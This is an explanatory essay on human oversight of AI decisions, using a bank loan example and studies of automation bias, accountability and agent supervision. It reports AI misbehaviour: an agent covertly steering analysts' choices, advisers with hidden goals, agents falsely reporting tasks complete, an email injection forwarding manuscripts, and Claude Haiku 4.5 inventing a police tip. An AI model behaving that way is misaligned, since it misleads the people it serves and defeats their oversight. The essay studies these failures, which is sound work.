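| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row shows 12% fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial established that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse on this measure. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that the method also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

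In another study with the same kind of image, radiologists often failed to catch wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

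Both results can be true, because the experiment measured how people respond to errors and the trial measured how well a whole screening procedure works. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, the very experienced radiologists rate about 71% of mammograms correctly. If only 2% were wrong, they would rate almost 82% correctly without being any better at noticing errors, because wrong suggestions would be too rare to lower the average much.

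The Swedish trial differed in other ways too. Its AI system was trained on more than 200,000 real examinations, while Dratsch's readers saw simulated suggestions. The system marked places on the image that a radiologist could check, and a second radiologist also read the images it rated most likely to show cancer. The radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced.

Some of this carries over to lending. The bank could send unusual applications to two officers, and its software could highlight the winter months on the income graph instead of showing only a low score. But good averages would not reassure the shop owner, because the bank depends on its officers most for files like hers, where the scoring system is weakest. The trial shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but not how often they rejected a wrong suggestion.

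### Does accountability make reviewers more careful?

None of these experiments varied whether people had to justify their decisions to anyone. Psychologists had studied that question much earlier, partly because NASA was worried about pilots.

In the 1990s, Skitka reported in *Automation* on an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target in view while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

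These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. They still did better with the aid overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 instead of 84 without it. So a reviewer can know that a system makes mistakes, benefit from it in general and still follow it when a glance at a gauge would have shown that it was wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students made fewer such errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is direct evidence that having to explain themselves makes people check.

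Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a flight simulation, and it made no significant difference to their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who considered themselves accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Still, these results suggest that a new line in the officers' contracts will achieve little by itself.

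Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and found that it improves thinking only under specific conditions. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they decided than with the result. In a report on intelligence analysis, the US National Academies cite this review, call accountability "no panacea" and want careful field trials before agencies rely on it.

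Timing matters because people who have already made up their minds tend to defend themselves. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a study in which Tetlock had people judge a murder case. Accountability made them process the evidence more carefully only if they knew before seeing it that they would have to answer for their judgments. So if a manager first asks for reasons after the shop owner complains, the officer may give a better defence of the refusal than she had when she made it. Random checks that officers know about in advance are more promising, since they can affect the decision itself.

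Having to answer for a decision may also not help if people know what their audience thinks. In another of Tetlock's studies, some people had to explain themselves to someone whose liberal or conservative views they knew. They moved their stated opinions towards that person's and didn't think any harder. When people didn't know the audience's views, they considered more sides of the question and tried to anticipate objections. If a credit manager often praises the scoring system, her officers learn that she wants them to agree with it.

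Accountability can make judgement worse. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. For example, someone with good evidence that an applicant will repay a loan may become less sure after reading that the applicant plays tennis. People who had to justify their predictions were more prone to this than people who didn't, presumably because they were trying to take everything into account. An officer who expects questions about every line of a file might also try to take every detail into account.

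Courts could be putting the wrong kind of pressure on doctors. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors expect juries to side with the AI, the safest course is to agree with it, even when they have good reasons not to. The court is then an audience with known views and an interest in the outcome, nearly the opposite of what Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

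The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study raise a related concern. If officers put their employer's interests first, making them more accountable to the employer could make them more careful about defaults without making them fairer to applicants. So it matters whom they answer to, because a reviewer who expects questions from both an equality body and the credit manager can't satisfy both by guessing what one of them wants to hear.

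### Do oversight rules legitimise faulty systems?

Some critics think the rules themselves do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can introduce a controversial algorithm, point to the official who checks it and avoid harder questions about whether to use it at all. If something goes wrong, the official may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm first, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval through a democratic process.

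The experiments support a weaker version of the first part of his argument. Participants in the heart-sound study were right about 58% of the last ten recordings, when the system alone would have been right about none. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that people have taken control of autonomous cars in danger and that child welfare experts have corrected faulty algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Reviewers seem to do better when a mistake is obvious or when they know something the system doesn't.

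The second part is about how institutions behave, so experiments on individual reviewers can't settle it. British law gives it some support, because a bank owes an applicant fewer safeguards if an officer takes a meaningful part in the decision, whether or not she is good at catching errors. In the Netherlands, civil servants checked every application with a high risk score, and the tax office still used the model for years. But nobody has shown that the office would have abandoned the model if the law had forbidden it to rely on these checks, and it might have automated the suspensions as well.

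Others accept much of the same evidence but draw a milder conclusion. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argues that organisations should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case. The Parliament Magazine's article proposes mandatory tests of human oversight, and Laux also wants organisations to test their reviewers. Green asks for evidence too, so the disagreement is mainly about what should happen when there isn't any. If a bank merely removes an ineffective reviewer, the shop owner is left with only the system. It makes more sense to forbid the bank from counting that reviewer as a safeguard and require it to justify the system by other means, such as independent tests and a real chance to appeal.

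A bank could gather such evidence quite cheaply. It could take old applications where experienced officers agree on the correct assessment, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the daily work, making sure that no real customer is affected. If an officer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from 19% to 64%, which is too wide a range to judge her by. If her team catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%, so the bank's officers probably miss more than half of such errors. Officers who know about the test may also check more carefully, because they can't tell which files they will be asked about.

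The result applies only to the kinds of error the bank thought to plant. If nobody at the bank has realised that the system misreads seasonal income, the test won't include a case like a seaside ice cream shop, and officers could pass the test and still refuse the shop's owner a loan.

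## Do the reasons people give show how they decided?

If the shop owner complains, the credit manager will ask the loan officer why she refused the loan, and much of the review depends on her answer. The manager can check parts of her answer against the log, such as whether she opened last summer's accounts, but no log records what convinced her. Careful questioning may expose an officer who lies about her reasons, but it is much less useful when she sincerely believes an explanation that is wrong.

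### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

The best evidence on this problem in AI-assisted work is a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin examined who makes the judgement calls when an expert works with an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task on its own. People usually assume that the expert makes these calls, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

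Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, to evaluate an advice service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise close it. To estimate the effect, the analysts had to make four choices about method. Each choice had two defensible options and could move the estimate by several percentage points.

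For every analyst and every choice, a virtual coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the strongest honest case for that option. They forbade it to lie or invent data, and allowed it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew nothing about the coin. A Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each choice:

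| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining, or differences between farms after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that joined, or all members | 81% |

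Overall, the analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference for an option made analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. If nobody deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent recommended, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent preferred, and half of those choices matched the agent's preference by chance.

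In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Analysts then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. When the agent proposed changing two choices in the plan, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

On most decisions, the analysts had not stated a view for the agent to overcome. The German website KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the decisions.

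A separate coin toss determined whether the agent favoured extending or closing the service. The agent had less influence here. Among analysts whose agent favoured extending the service, 54% recommended extending it, compared with 36% of those whose agent favoured closing it. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). By then the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less room for judgement.

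But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the agent's assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. The figure needs confirming because there were so few analysts, but it suggests that an agent can shape a conclusion without recommending it.

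The same thing could happen at a bank that lets AI draft its memos on business loans. The shop owner's debt payments were 37.5% of her average income last year, below the bank's limit of 40%. But if she earned less in the two years before, the same payments could be 41.4% of her three-year average. Either period is defensible, since last year is more recent and a three-year average smooths out the effect of weather on her income. If the loan officer accepts whichever period the memo uses, that choice practically settles the outcome before the officer reads the recommendation.

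### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the other, without letting them look back at their conversations with the agent. The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. Yet 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

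The analysts' confidence would not have helped a supervisor identify those who had followed the agent on all four choices either. On a scale from 0 to 100, those analysts rated their confidence in their conclusion at 71 on average, compared with 73 for analysts who had departed from the agent at least once.

The researchers asked why one option was better, not where the idea had come from, so many analysts may not have thought the agent worth mentioning. It would be unfair to conclude that they were hiding something. Someone who repeats an argument may still understand it. A judge may adopt a barrister's argument almost word for word, and we still regard the judgment as hers.

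But the judge has heard the other side, whereas according to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. If the coin had landed differently, most of the analysts would have made the opposite choice and presumably defended it with the opposite arguments. Their reasons may have been good, but they don't explain why the analysts chose that option.

### The quality of the work, and the limits of the trial

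Another 11 analysts worked without AI. Graders who didn't know which analysts had used AI found serious errors in the work of six of these 11, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The group is also so small that its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. Still, a bank that banned AI to protect its officers' independence could easily end up with worse decisions.

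How people use an agent seems to matter too. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent had done, and they finished less of the test.

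The Anthropic trial has other limits. It used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan for evaluating the results only after 17 participants had started. Above all, they told the agent to take sides, which a bank's software would not normally do.

But agents have preferences even without such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. In ordinary use, it would therefore tend to favor the same options for everyone. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. If ten loan officers separately defend a three-year average, their manager may take this as strong support for that method, even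 though the same system suggested it to all of them.

### People misjudged their own reasons before AI

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but many more shoppers chose the rightmost pair than the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

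Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their choices by looking for a plausible reason. People expect stockings to differ in quality, so a shopper cites quality as the reason for choosing a pair. On this theory, people are often right about their own reasons because the plausible cause is often the real one, but they may know no more about it than an onlooker would. A loan officer who says that falling income decided an application could be reporting what usually decides such applications.

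In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their co-authors showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, an experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they justified a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that the face they had actually picked didn't have. The researchers called this choice blindness.

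Professionals may also misjudge their reasons for decisions more important than these trivial choices. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked students and experienced estate agents to value property, and varied the listing price they saw. The price swayed the agents as much as the students, and experience mainly gave the agents a more convincing explanation for their valuations. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

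Requarth also describes an experiment in which biased autocomplete offered suggestions as people wrote essays on contentious issues. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and most didn't notice. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them afterwards made a difference.

People may not notice when an adviser pushes them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment with 233 people, some of whom had an AI adviser with a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. In decisions about money, the two versions of this adviser shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87% and 79% of participants called these versions helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral adviser. An officer who tells her manager that the system has been very useful may be sincere, but the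 manager learns little from this about how the system influenced her decisions.

### A good reason and a true cause

An explanation of a refusal can be a justification or a causal account. A justification gives the facts and standards that support the refusal, and someone can test it by checking the figures and asking whether the standard is sensible. A causal account identifies what made the officer refuse, including things she might not think of as reasons, such as the order in which she read the file. Testing it requires finding out what she would have done if the supposed cause had been absent.

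The shop owner mainly needs a justification. If her payments exceed a reasonable limit, the refusal may be sound even if the officer took the argument from an AI memo. But the refusal is unsound if the bank used the wrong income, no matter how independently the officer thought. The shop owner can check a figure, but not what the officer was thinking.

She still needs the justification to be connected to the result. Suppose she reduces her payments to 38% of her income, as the letter implied she should, and the bank refuses her again for a reason it had never mentioned. The reason in the first letter was defensible, but it wasn't the one that mattered. The bank can guard against this by promising to withdraw the refusal and decide again if she disproves its stated grounds. It can make this promise even if the officer is a poor judge of her own motives.

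Discrimination is different, because the cause of a refusal may itself make it unlawful. If the shop's district or the owner's accent was decisive, citing a sound figure for the owner's debts doesn't remedy that. The officer's account is especially weak evidence here, since she may sincerely deny the influence, as the estate agents did. Comparing how the bank treats similar applicants who differ in district or ethnicity gives better evidence.

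The supervisor needs the justification to decide whether the refusal should stand, and the causal account to find out whether the officer's review added anything to the system's recommendation. KIberblick notes that organisations treat a signature as evidence of independent judgement, and that the trial casts doubt on this evidence. The same doubt applies to a well-written explanation above the signature.

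An officer can give excellent reasons for a decision without knowing how much the system influenced it, which complicates Coeckelbergh's demand that decision-makers know what they are doing. The duty to explain is still useful, because stating a reason opens the decision to correction, whoever thought of the reason first. But a supervisor shouldn't treat a fluent explanation as proof that the officer checked the recommendation, or a mistaken account of her motives as a lie. It is fairer to judge the officer on things she could control, such as which documents she opened and whether she looked for reasons to grant the loan.

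### Writing down a view first

The simplest remedy is for the officer to record what she would do before she sees the system's advice. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first didn't make participants more accurate, and in the Anthropic trial, most analysts who had already stated a view abandoned it when the agent disagreed. So recording her view first probably won't do much to make the officer resist bad advice.

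A note written before the decision is more useful as evidence. If the officer wrote "lend, strong summer trade" at 10:05 and refused the loan at 10:16, the manager knows that something changed her mind and can ask what it was. The officer may have a good answer, for example that the system found an unpaid debt she had overlooked. If she can name no new fact or argument, the change deserves a closer look.

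The form should let the officer write that she doesn't know yet. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With access to AI, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or it simply appeared. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors helped only partly. If the score is already on the screen when the officer opens the file, the bank may never find out that she was unsure.

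### Showing the case for both options

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. In the loan case, the memo would give the reasons for using last year's income and the reasons for using a three-year average, and show that the shop passes under one and fails under the other. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) wants to be able to say how his conclusions would change under alternative choices before he puts his name to an analysis.

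Having the agent argue both sides seems the most promising remedy for choices like those in the trial, since its influence came largely from arguing for only one. But the trial didn't test this. The same system would write both arguments and might make one more persuasive. Officers with eight minutes per file may also skip the second argument. And when an applicant's debts take up 90% of her income, an eloquent case for lending could do harm. A bank could start with applications near the limit, where a different choice of method would change the result.

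### Keeping the conversation

Herdağdelen and colleagues had the analysts' conversations with the agent, so they could show that the analysts repeated its arguments. A bank that keeps only the final memo and the officer's note can't check whether the officer did the same. If it keeps the full exchange, a manager can see who first proposed the three-year average and whether the officer asked about anything else.

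The trial also weakens the case for a recommendation by Kasneci and Kasneci, who want screens for important decisions to include a field where people give reasons in their own words. People may fill it with the system's words instead. Software can find copied sentences in an officer's notes, but it has more trouble with paraphrases, and a match doesn't show that the officer failed to think. Recording every exchange also has drawbacks, because officers who know that their manager reads their questions may stop asking naive ones or put them to a chatbot on their own phones.

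No record of a single case can show what the officer would have done with different advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues could measure the agent's influence only by varying its preferences at random across many decisions. A bank could do the same with old applications near the limit, so that no customer is affected. Suppose officers assess 200 of them, each with a recommendation to lend or to refuse chosen by coin toss. If they refuse 70 of the 100 with advice to refuse and 30 of the 100 with advice to lend, the advice moves their decisions by about 40 percentage points, give or take 13. This test is easier to run than one with planted errors because the bank doesn't need to know which applicants would have repaid. The bank can then compare the result with how many officers mention the recommendation in their reasons.

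## Who answers when an AI agent acts faster than anyone can review?

A bank can test how much advice sways its officers only if they still make the decisions. It could instead give the whole application to an AI agent, which would request the shop owner's documents, choose which months of income to count, calculate what she can afford and write to her, without waiting for anyone to approve each step. The loan officer would supervise hundreds of applications without deciding any of them.

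### Too many steps, and totals that come too late

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a secretary agent that works for the head of a research group. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

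Suppose an AI agent answers 40 messages an hour for eight hours, and its reviewer takes a minute to check each one. She would spend five hours and 20 minutes a day checking, and might as well answer most of the messages herself. At ten seconds each, checking would take only 53 minutes, but she would hardly be reading what she approved.

The group leader could look at a weekly summary instead. Suppose it shows that the agent declined 50 of 100 meeting requests, which seems reasonable for a busy person. But the agent declined 15 of the 20 requests from students and only 35 of the 80 from everyone else. Each refusal made sense by itself, because students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the free slots. The group leader would never have chosen to neglect her students, and the total doesn't show that she has. A better summary might show it, but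 by then a student could have missed advice needed before a deadline.

In a second example from Baum and colleagues, the agent forwards unpublished manuscripts. Each time, someone has asked for the manuscript and it is relevant to the conversation. After half a dozen messages, confidential work is circulating widely, and she can't call it back.

### Rules first, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues propose that she do much of the overseeing before the agent starts, by writing a "normative agenda". This sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. For example, it might have to ask before sending an unpublished manuscript outside the group, or after declining a third student in one week.

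This resembles an ex ante rule, but she writes it for one agent in one job and keeps revising it. A human secretary would need less in writing, because he would learn from colleagues that students matter to her, and she could ask him whether he understood why. Baum and colleagues think she can't rely on either with an AI agent, so she has to spell out commitments that people in her position usually leave unsaid.

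The agenda should also contain reasons, because a fixed list of rules can't anticipate every exception. For example, "Decline journalists you don't know" is sensible unless the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator.

The agent then acts by itself except where the agenda requires it to stop. Afterwards she compares what it did with what she wrote. She may find a priority she had never put into words, or a case where the agent had to choose between two considerations she hadn't ranked. The students can object too. She revises the agenda, and the agent works under the new version.

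This oversight works only if the software can represent reasons with exceptions, keep logs that a person can read across many actions, and apply a revision before the next round. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these conditions. They cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't, so the person overseeing an agent can't rely on its own account of its work. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using an agent for a high-risk purpose if the conditions can't be met.

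### Four ways it can fail

When something goes wrong, the stage at which it happened helps to determine who must answer for it. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | She never wrote that students take priority over journalists, so the agent turns students away | The group leader |
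| Translation: the software doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can follow | She writes that only co-authors may see a manuscript, but the software reduces this to "known contacts" | The provider |
| Compliance: the agent doesn't follow the agenda while it works | The agent has the right rule, but hidden instructions in an email get it to forward the manuscript anyway | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The log lists every declined student, but she never opens it | The group leader, or the provider if the log is unreadable |

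To tell these failures apart, a supervisor needs the agenda as it stood that day, the instructions the software gave the agent, and an independent record of what the agent did. A supervisor who sees only the final email can't tell a translation failure from a badly written rule.

The same test could help at the bank. If nobody told the agent to count a seasonal business's income over twelve months, the bank should answer for it. If the bank did tell it and the vendor's software dropped the instruction, the vendor has to explain why. But the shop owner can't see which happened, so she needs to be able to start with the bank. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it covers institutions, shared supervision or agents that negotiate with each other, and a bank might involve all three.

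### A duty to answer without fault

Now suppose none of the four failures occurred. The group leader wrote a careful agenda, the software followed it, and she read the logs every week. The agent still exposed a confidential draft through a kind of exchange that nobody had seen before. She neither controlled nor foresaw the leak, so it seems to fall into the responsibility gap.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that somebody must still answer for such harm. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault.

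He illustrates it with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver was careful, but all drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions, so the parents can demand an answer from him. He has to tell them what happened and what care he took, and acknowledge his part in it, even though he can avoid blame by showing that he was careful. When the facts are clear, a short answer may be enough. Strict liability in law is harsher, because a defendant can't escape it by proving that he was careful.

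To support this, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver can no longer protect the child, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents. Dismissing the death as bad luck would be disrespectful to them. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

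The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had no such opportunity at the moment of the accident. Kiener replies that the driver had one earlier, when he could take precautions. The group leader has an earlier opportunity every time she revises the agenda.

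With AI, many people usually meet Kiener's two conditions. In one of his examples, Carol has designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip wet roads poorly. The car crashes only because these two problems coincide. Kiener holds each of them fully answerable, because another cause doesn't excuse either of them. He concludes that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap that others see.

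When many people could answer for what an AI system does, nobody can demand an answer from every engineer, tester and user, and it seems unfair to pick out one of them. Baum and colleagues think this is manageable, because people only have to decide who answers in which order. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position can volunteer, which avoids singling anyone out arbitrarily. A bank could do this by naming, in its refusal letters, an office that will answer first and get whatever it needs from the vendor.

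Whether this closes the gap depends on what people think is missing. The shop owner would have somebody to ask even if nobody was at fault. But she might also want compensation, which strict answerability doesn't settle, or someone she can justly resent, as April did. Kiener replies that blame may be unnecessary once people reliably answer to each other, and that an inquiry can still uncover fault.

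Kiener's account fits the lorry driver's case better than the bank's. "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" may be all the driver can offer. But the shop owner needs to know which months of income the agent counted, and Kiener says answering doesn't require a detailed explanation. So strict answerability can supplement the bank's duty to give reasons but can't replace it.

### Luck, and the appearance of control

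Suppose two group leaders write equally careful agendas for their agents. One agent runs into a situation that neither agenda covers and lets a student down, while the other never faces that situation. It seems unfair to judge the first agent's leader more harshly.

Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal only redistributes moral luck. A leader without an agenda depends on whether the agent happens to act well, while a leader with one depends on whether she happened to anticipate the cases that came up. They reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, however things turn out, but that bad luck doesn't put them at fault. An unlucky leader can excuse herself by showing that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

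This reply is reasonable if the people who hear her excuse can set hindsight aside, as a supervisor must when reviewing a loan refusal.

The other objection is that agendas, logs and revision dates can look like control when nobody is in control. Ben Green made a similar complaint about policies that require human oversight. Baum and colleagues reply that their proposal would make the pretence easier to recognise. An agenda copied from a template won't contain reasons that fit the job, and filing a log is different from comparing it with the agenda. The group leader remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork.

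They admit that none of this prevents the pretence and that somebody still has to notice it. The group leader inspects her own agent under her own agenda, so it may take an auditor, or a student whose requests keep being refused, to find out that she hasn't revised anything for a year.

### Agents can wear down their supervisors

Reading logs and revising an agenda take concentration and a good knowledge of the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" by eroding that concentration and knowledge.

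Human oversight can weaken within a working day. Agents keep asking for permission, and people who approve one request after another stop reading them, a problem known in the literature as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can follow.

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most. This loss of readiness builds up over months and is a problem for the escalation conditions in an agenda. If the bank's agent handles ordinary applications and passes on the unusual ones, officers get the hardest files after a year without assessing an ordinary one.

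Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that make errors harder to notice. Agents might also learn which failures users tend to miss.

Research on automation goes back decades, but there is still little evidence on AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, a very different task from supervising an agent. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction that they don't test.

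They want developers to build in some friction. The software could ask the user for her own decision before showing the agent's, or ask at an important step what evidence would change her mind. It could refuse to take a consequential action until she explicitly verifies it. To save her attention for such moments, it could group related actions for her to review together and automatically run the checks that need no judgement.

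Employers would also have to change the work. They should give supervisors breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the job without AI. Supervisors shouldn't benefit from approving the agent's work or have output targets that discourage scrutiny. Employers could also plant known errors, or watch for people who review increasingly fast while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

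These measures won't all work equally well. In the heart-sound experiment, for instance, asking for the user's own view first didn't make people more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, and note that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the judgement of someone who is already tired.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan the user has to follow as it runs. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but an explanation doesn't help someone who is too tired to read it. Still others expect better-trained agents to make supervision unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that training on careless approvals could make the problem worse.

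A bank officer who misses an agent's error after hours of approving requests arguably shouldn't answer for it alone, because the bank set her hours and targets and the vendor designed the screen she used.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The model invented the tip's claim that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields blank, so the police could not use the form to contact the sender.

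Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive. But the company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Baum and colleagues would call this a specification failure. It shows why they want people to write down even the rules a temporary clerk wouldn't need to be told, such as not inventing evidence in a murder case.

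Inspection was slow as well:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report, and the police alert the public | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A rule requiring immediate reporting would have saved only the last nine of the 81 days before the police heard. The other 72 passed because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the tip, so faster inspection would have shortened the delay much more.

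Anthropic answered as a company, and says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved in this and similar cases. It withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned which city was involved because the police said so, as O'Mara (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*. The police haven't disclosed which murder the tip concerned.

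Anthropic itself chose most of the known consequences. It ended the testing process that produced the tip. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police could demand better safeguards but didn't decide what the company would change. IANS reports that the disclosures also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

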